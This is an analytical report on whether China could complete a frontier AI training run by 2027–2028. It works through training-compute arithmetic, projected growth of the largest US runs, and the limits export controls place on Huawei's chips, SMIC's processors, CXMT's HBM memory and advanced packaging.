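# Whether China can mount a frontier AI training run by 2027–2028

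## The argument and the arithmetic of a training run

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained AI model into a working one. It takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and a frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. Frontier runs have grown more than fourfold a year. Some AI forecasters argue that Chinese developers cannot keep up because US export controls limit the chips they can buy and China's own factories make too few. They conclude that no Chinese developer could complete a frontier run in a reasonable time by 2027 or 2028.

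Much of the argument is arithmetic, which is fairly easy to check. But it is easy to be off by a factor of two or four, because people who write about AI chips use several units and do not always mean the same thing by "frontier".

### What the chips do during training

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a set of instructions for multiplying and adding them. The parameters start as random values. During training, the chips take in a batch of text and use the parameters to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. They then measure how far off the predictions were and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with new batches, through trillions of tokens.

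Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A standard rule of thumb for a model that uses all its parameters on every token is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (12 followed by 25 zeros). This total, called the run's training compute, covers the final training of one model but not the earlier experiments or the model's later use.

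Counting operations has two advantages over counting chips or dollars. First, the total is the same on any machine, though a faster cluster finishes sooner. Second, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that chipmakers rate their products in FLOP per second, so dividing the number of operations in a run by the speed of the cluster gives the time the run takes.

### From chips to days

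The formula has four factors:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia that this overhead grows once a run spans tens of thousands of chips.

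A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known run of 2025, would take about 167 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 35% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 35% of that peak, or about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the run takes 14.4 million seconds.

Because the factors multiply, a shortfall in one requires a proportional increase in another. With 50,000 chips, the same run takes 334 days; with 100,000 chips at 25% utilisation, it takes 234. The table repeats the calculation for other chips, mostly using 16-bit speeds from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). For Huawei's Ascend 950DT, it uses an 8-bit speed from Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia.

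| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | H100s with the same speed | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1 | 167 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 73 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 0.38 | 440 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 0.76 | 220 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit) | 0.5 | 331 |

Assuming 35% utilisation for every chip probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, since Blablová and Rahman describe utilisation in large clusters of them as historically poor. The peak speeds are also uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists published 16-bit figures for the 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second.

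### H100-equivalents, and the trouble with precision

Most estimates of national chip supply use the unit in the table's third column, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipments, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Some sources use B300-equivalents, each worth about 2.5 H100e at 16 bits. Both units compare only peak speed and leave out memory, networking and software, which matter a good deal for Chinese chips.

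Numerical precision causes more confusion than the choice of reference chip. Chips can work on numbers of 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed. The H100 is therefore rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Comparing chips at the same precision avoids the problem. So does total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, which multiplies speed by bit length. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800.

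Mixing precisions can distort a comparison badly. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from a Washington think tank, credits the leading US labs with 2.21 million H100s at 4,000 trillion FLOP per second each, and finds that they have about 30 times the capacity that China wanted from a national computing network by 2025. But 4,000 trillion is four times the H100's 16-bit speed, whereas Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, gives the Chinese target at 32 bits. With both figures at 16 bits, by the rough rule above, the ratio drops from 30 to less than 4. (Harithas's main case rests on counts of chips, so it survives the correction.)

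The Ascend 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. If an American developer trains at 8 bits and a Chinese developer has to train at 16, a 910C is worth 0.38 of an H100, compared with 0.76 when both train at 16.

### Three meanings of "frontier run"

The simplest definition of a frontier run is a fixed size, such as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of what others do later. By this definition, China's position improves with every chip it adds. Blablová and Rahman estimated in mid-2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. That is enough for 20 runs of this size at peak speed, or seven at 35% utilisation.

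The requirement is harder to meet if the Chinese run must match the largest runs in the world when it ends. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the growth in frontier training compute at 4.2 times a year since 2018. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts it at 4.8, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6. Two years of growth at those central rates would multiply the requirement by 18 to 23, and the 100,000 H100s that needed 167 days would then need eight to ten and a half years. A slower run must also meet a larger requirement, because the largest runs elsewhere keep growing until it ends.

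Many people who ask about frontier runs want to know whether China can produce a model as capable as the world's best, and don't care about either figure. Compute and capability are related, but better algorithms and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) can achieve the same capability with fewer operations. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year even though the United States had roughly ten times China's total compute.

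It is consistent to think that China could reach a fixed target but not a moving one. Harithas more or less holds this view. He thinks China can assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, and possibly of 300,000 to 500,000, but that its patchwork of supplies will fail once a single run requires millions of chips.

### The premises

Spelled out, the case for a Chinese shortfall has five premises:

1. The compute that a frontier run requires grows fast.
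2. The compute that China can make, buy or rent grows more slowly.
3. Only part of that compute can serve any one run.
4. Running for longer cannot close the gap.
5. Training more efficiently cannot close it either.

Export controls are the main reason to expect slow growth in China's supply of AI chips. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. Nvidia then sold China slightly modified chips that stayed within the limits, and in 2023 the United States tightened the rule. The United States and its allies also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, which has kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, well behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds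 it data, to the controls.

McGuire argues most directly from these controls. He calculates that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates for 2025, and kept expanding, the computing power of its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figures support his conclusion. They put Huawei's output at about 530,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 and 880,000 in 2026, a 1.7-fold increase in a year when the frontier, on trend, grows more than fourfold. The Institute for Progress also expects Huawei's peak production to fall well short of Chinese demand. It adds that with Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), Chinese labs could build training clusters as capable as American ones at 50% extra cost. The premise about supply is therefore partly a forecast of US policy, including how well a November 2026 rule on renting compute abroad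 works.

A single training run needs an absolute quantity of compute, so Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is more useful for comparing how many models and users each side can support than for judging whether one run is possible. If one cluster held all 880,000 H100e of Huawei's 2026 production and reached 35% utilisation, it would finish the example run in 19 days. For a single run, the argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that only part of the supply can be used for it.

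There is good evidence that that claim is true today. About half of the chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 are a variant that Huawei designed for serving models to users. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, less than a tenth of one year's production.

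The claim is weaker as a limit on what China could do, because a government can pool chips. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, assumes that China holds 15% of the world's advanced chips and puts two thirds of them into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world total, against 15 to 20% for the leading American company. *Why America Wins* concludes that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, a much milder result than being unable to mount a run. The 15% figure may be too high. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a list of findings from November 2026, puts China at about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022. If China pooled two thirds of that, the American leader would still have two to three times as much compute as the Chinese project.

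Heim objects on different grounds. He argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any individual run, just as a manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product. Even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. He allows that the controls may have more effect as clusters grow, since matching 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, more power and harder engineering.

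The case for a shortfall rests partly on the diminishing returns to longer training runs. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer could instead start later with better chips and methods. Stretching the example run from 167 days to nine months would cut the H100s it needs from 100,000 to about 61,000. That reduction would offset much less than one year of growth in frontier training compute.

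The two sides disagree most about efficiency. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that better algorithms multiply compute but do not replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which themselves need compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Epoch AI doubts that copying and the spread of ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. But Harithas expects China to focus on algorithms that need less compute, because the controls reward it for doing so.

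Some people reject the pessimism about China more broadly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company gains from looser controls, has said that China is "right behind us". eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a panel that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. These are opinions about where things are heading, and neither comes with a calculation. The Chinese company Meituan provides more concrete counter-evidence with its claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips were as fast as the Ascend 910C and ran at 35% utilisation for nine months, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 60% of the example run.

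## How much compute a frontier run will need

The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and listed no larger run as of September 2026. The largest runs of 2027 and 2028 are harder to estimate because they depend on what American companies do, and those companies do not publish the size of their runs.

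### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Record training compute rose 25-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, or about fourfold a year. The rate is fivefold if the series ends at Grok 3, so it is sensitive to the choice of final model. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

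These figures are estimates, not developers' own counts. Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, which would cost about $490 million to rent. It based this on what it knew about the chips used for Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Its main evidence was xAI's public statements, which it warns are often vague.

The chip-hour and FLOP figures for Grok 4 are consistent if the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, which would be very high, or at 29% of their 8-bit peak. At a more typical 35% of the 16-bit peak, 246 million chip-hours would give only 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Grok 4 FLOP figure, the usual starting point for projections, could therefore be too high by more than half, even if the number of hours is right.

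Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, than about how many operations the training took. Using satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate, it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation, those ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, treats a tenfold increase over GPT-4 as known, which would be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

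When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. It has used this method on Chinese models, but the method would overestimate their compute if they were trained unusually efficiently or on the outputs of a stronger model.

### A rough figure for 2026

By October 2026 nobody had published a FLOP estimate for that year's leading closed models. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it had little data on closed models after early 2025.

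Enough is known about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a rough calculation of its training compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. According to the timeline *GPT 6*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that the company was training what he expected to be the world's best model at its first site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s that month, or about 110,000 B200s, which is consistent with Brockman's figure.

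A three- to six-month run on 100,000 B200s at 35% utilisation would use between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. If the compute used in the largest training run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. That is above the range at either precision. Threefold annual growth would give 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the 8-bit range.

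This evidence is weak because another company may have trained a larger model, and Abilene's capacity had doubled by late May, possibly during the run. But it is the best available check on the trend since Grok 4, and it suggests growth closer to threefold than fivefold.

### How fast runs have grown

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which differ partly because they cover different models and years. Its current headline figure is fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. For the ten largest models at each point since 2018, Epoch AI finds 4.17, with a 10th-to-90th-percentile range of 3.74 to 4.62. It also splits this slower trend into parts:

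| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.17 because Epoch AI lacks some values for some models. Utilisation may have added a little. It rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because that was too few models.

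Of the factors driving compute growth, run length is the most likely to stop growing soon. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth has to come from the chips. When Epoch AI recalculated the frontier trend as if every run had lasted a year, growth fell from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3. At the rates in the table, more and faster chips alone give 2.4-fold growth.

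### Projections for 2027 and 2028

The next table extrapolates from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 at four growth rates, and is not a forecast. The chip columns give the number of H100s needed to finish each run in 180 days, at 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation. Training at 8-bit precision would halve the number of chips.

| Growth per year | Largest run, mid-2027 (FLOP) | H100s for six months | Largest run, mid-2028 (FLOP) | H100s for six months |
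|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.8 million | 1.35 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 million |
| 4× | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 million | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 5.9 million |
| 5× | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 million | 6 × 10²⁸ | 12 million |
| 6× | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 20 million |

The projections depend more on the assumed growth rate than on the uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute. If Grok 4 took 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every number in the table would fall by about 40%. But the threefold and fivefold projections differ by a factor of 2.8 in 2027 and 4.6 in 2028.

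### Reasons to expect slower growth

Each whole-number GPT before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decrease in terms of the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching goals such as solving a problem correctly. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to make post-training much more productive. In Epoch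 AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding.

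Other developers also did well with smaller runs. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, or under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly outperform its rivals. So for a while the largest runs did not produce the best models, and a developer could reach the frontier of capability with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

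Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. While post-training was 1% of the total, they could do that without adding much to the whole run. After two such increases, however, it would equal pre-training, and any further increase would make the whole run noticeably larger. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

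Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The rough figures above support the prediction, since the bottom of Astra's range is higher than the top of GPT-4.5's. OpenAI also describes Astra as the product of "big bets" on pre-training and reinforcement learning.

A second reason for caution is that developers spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. These are shares of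 spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because experiments leave chips idle more often.

If those shares are typical, a developer spends roughly three to nine times as much on other research compute as on its final runs, much of it to find out what to train. A company that learns from the leaders' results should be able to skip some of that spending. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Neither Chinese company's spending was near the frontier. The shares imply that each spent about $30 million on final runs in roughly a year, compared with $490 million for Grok 4 alone.

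The small share also gives an American company room for a larger run. OpenAI could double its largest run without renting more chips if it gave up some experiments. That choice depends on whether the larger run or the experiments would improve its models more, and in 2025 OpenAI decided against a larger run.

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute a worse measure of how many chips a developer needs. Models spend much of this stage generating answers, and Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it than for pre-training, which means the same cluster performs fewer operations in the same time. Epoch AI left the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its original trend because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. This use of compute is harder to treat as a special case now that language models also generate much of the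 data they learn from.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. A pause delays runs but doesn't reduce the number of chips available. With fivefold annual growth, a three-month delay to every large run would lower the mid-2027 estimate by a third, from 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 8.4 × 10²⁷. A pause would have to last much longer, or happen repeatedly, to substantially change the estimate for 2028. A pause would also give a Chinese developer time to catch up only if that developer kept training.

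### What American data centres could support

American companies are building enough capacity for much larger runs. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100e for xAI's Colossus 2 in July 2026, 2 million for a Google site in October 2027 and 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Epoch AI's dataset covers only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, but Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and doubts that many bigger ones exist.

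These sites are already at least partly built. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon runs for Anthropic had a capacity of 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, more than the average electricity use of San Diego. Colossus 2 was at 946 megawatts and Abilene at 824. Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

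A six-month run ending in mid-2027 would have to start around January, when the largest sites should have about 1.1 million H100e. At 35% utilisation, such a site could perform 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits or 1.2 × 10²⁸ at 8 bits. For a run ending in mid-2028, a site with 3.7 million H100e could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 16 bits or 4 × 10²⁸ at 8 bits. In both years, one site would be enough for the threefold projection at either precision. Even at 8 bits, it would fall slightly short of the fivefold projection in 2027 and about a third short in 2028.

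A training run can use more compute than any single site has, because developers can spread it over several sites. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough compute, its chief system architect said in an interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. But a company may divide a site among many jobs, including serving users, so a run may get much less than the site's full capacity.

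Another way to estimate the 2027 runs is to start from a company's total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its compute in each of the two previous years. It split this about evenly between research and serving users. If its compute quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, OpenAI will start 2027 with about 7 million H100e, about half of them for research.

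If OpenAI put a tenth of a year's research compute into one final run, about the share it gave to all its final runs in 2024, that run could use 700,000 H100e for six months. This would provide 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 16 bits or 7.5 × 10²⁷ at 8 bits, close to the threefold and fourfold projections for mid-2027. Reaching the fivefold projection would take a third of OpenAI's research chips for half a year, even at 8 bits. OpenAI could do that, but it would be a large change in how it uses its compute.

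Growth may slow after that, because the leading companies cannot add compute faster than the industry makes it indefinitely. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. Their share was probably 15–20% at the end of 2025, which leaves room for a few more years of such growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues, from Anthropic's case, that money is unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

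Very large runs are also harder to do efficiently. As more chips share the same calculation, each gets a smaller piece of it, and at some point moving data takes longer than computing with it. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this starts to lower utilisation substantially at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run. The fivefold projection for mid-2028 is three times that. A longer run can use more compute before utilisation falls, and if developers can process much larger batches of text between updates, the threshold rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The bottleneck therefore casts some doubt on the highest projections but does not rule them out.

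The compute used in the largest runs looks more likely to grow three to four times a year than five. That would bring it to 4.5 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-2027 and 1.35 to 3.2 × 10²⁸ in mid-2028, though a company that trained at 8 bits across several sites could go higher. Even the lowest of these figures is nine times Grok 4's compute. A run of that size at 16 bits would occupy about 840,000 H100s for six months, almost as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

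## How much compute China's own factories can supply

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, but roughly two fifths of that depends on foreign memory. Most of this memory comes from a stockpile that will probably run out by the end of that year, so how much compute China can supply in 2027 and 2028 depends on how fast its own factories can replace the foreign memory.

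One factory makes an AI chip's processor, another makes its memory, and a packaging plant joins them. China has trouble with all three steps, but in 2026 its worst shortage is of memory.

### Processors

A chip factory uses light to print many copies of a processor on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, and export controls keep the machines that produce it out of China. SMIC prints its finest layers in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error.

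SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser and TSMC to keep a twofold lead until 2030.

Another weakness of N+3 is its yield, the share of dies that work. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, reports on a phone processor that SMIC made with N+3. The company concluded that the process was good enough for phones but would have low yields on the much larger dies in AI chips.

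Defects are scattered across the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield falls exponentially with area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The table extends the example to Huawei's AI chips, using a standard formula for the number of dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer. SMIC does not publish its yields.

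| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone) | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Largest practical size | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

Both Ascend chips use two dies, so a wafer would yield 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, is slower than its 2025 chip, the 910C, probably because a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much computing power. McGuire takes the drop in speed as a possible sign that SMIC cannot make the faster chip in large numbers, and the per-wafer figures are consistent with that. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million of them for Huawei in violation of export controls.

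At 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 3,600 wafers a month. Estimates of China's capacity for such chips are far higher, but they disagree. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (Reuters, 2026) puts the whole country's capacity at less than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026.

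Even with the lower figure, Huawei's 950s would need less than a fifth of the capacity, which supports Patel and colleagues' view that processors are no longer the bottleneck. But Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity and raising prices, though that percentage covers all its production, including much simpler chips.

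SMIC's capacity would limit Huawei more than memory does in 2026 only if yields were several times worse than in the table or other customers took most of the wafers. It does matter to the smaller designers, who have to compete with Huawei for it.

### Memory

An HBM stack consists of ordinary memory dies connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is good at making the dies but has difficulty stacking them. It is the world's fourth-largest supplier of DRAM, the standard memory in computers, and has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month.

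According to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian report on an article in the Korean newspaper Chosun, only 25–30% of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 stacks pass the first tests. About 70% of those pass the final test, so 18–21% of all stacks pass. Each stack may have about 3,000 vertical connections, and a defect at any stage can ruin the stack.

Fixing CXMT's 20% yield may not take a huge improvement per layer. If each of the eight layers had the same independent chance of success, a 20% yield would mean that 82% of layers were good. Raising that to 90% would more than double the yield, to 43%, and raising it to 96% would bring the yield to about 70%. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* gives roughly the same yield for the market leader, SK Hynix, on the newer HBM3E.

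CXMT is also moving to HBM3E. Reuters' sources said in October 2026 that it would start limited production within two months, with a yield of 20–30%, and that its samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. In July, the consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* had described CXMT as one generation behind and already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E. The later reports of samples and limited production make that look premature.

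CXMT's HBM output is still unclear. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published by Tom's Hardware in November, says that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. In December, Hindustan Times reported that CXMT had started producing HBM3 but that only a fifth of it was usable. CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM and aims to finish it by the end of 2026.

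CXMT has plenty of money to solve the problem. It made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. But the memory boom behind that profit also makes HBM less attractive. CXMT's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of the year, and every wafer it turns into HBM is one it can't sell as ordinary memory. At a yield of 20%, HBM is an expensive use of those wafers, and CXMT has little reason to choose it unless the government pushes for it or Huawei pays a very high price.

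China relied mostly on foreign HBM in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

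### Packaging

The last step is to mount the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. A mistake here wastes every part in the package, including the scarce HBM. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for decades, and China can still buy many of the tools. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists this kind of advanced packaging among the technologies to which China's access is severely constrained.

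Packaging will matter more as Huawei tries to make faster chips. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950. Since N+4 increases density by only about 20%, most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies reduce yield, and larger packages are harder to assemble.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips. The figures in the H100e columns below are Epoch AI's chip counts multiplied by each chip's peak speed.

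| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpile | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The total is about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e that year, so Huawei's share would be less than 4%, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

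The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing users' prompts when serving a model, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth. Its memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The chips with HBM, which are better suited to training, provide only about 490,000 H100e, including about 120,000 from chips with Chinese HBM.

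The evidence for the four rows varies in quality. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The estimate of smuggled HBM is much weaker. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls it highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that smuggling through these two companies had stopped, though they thought it might continue through other routes.

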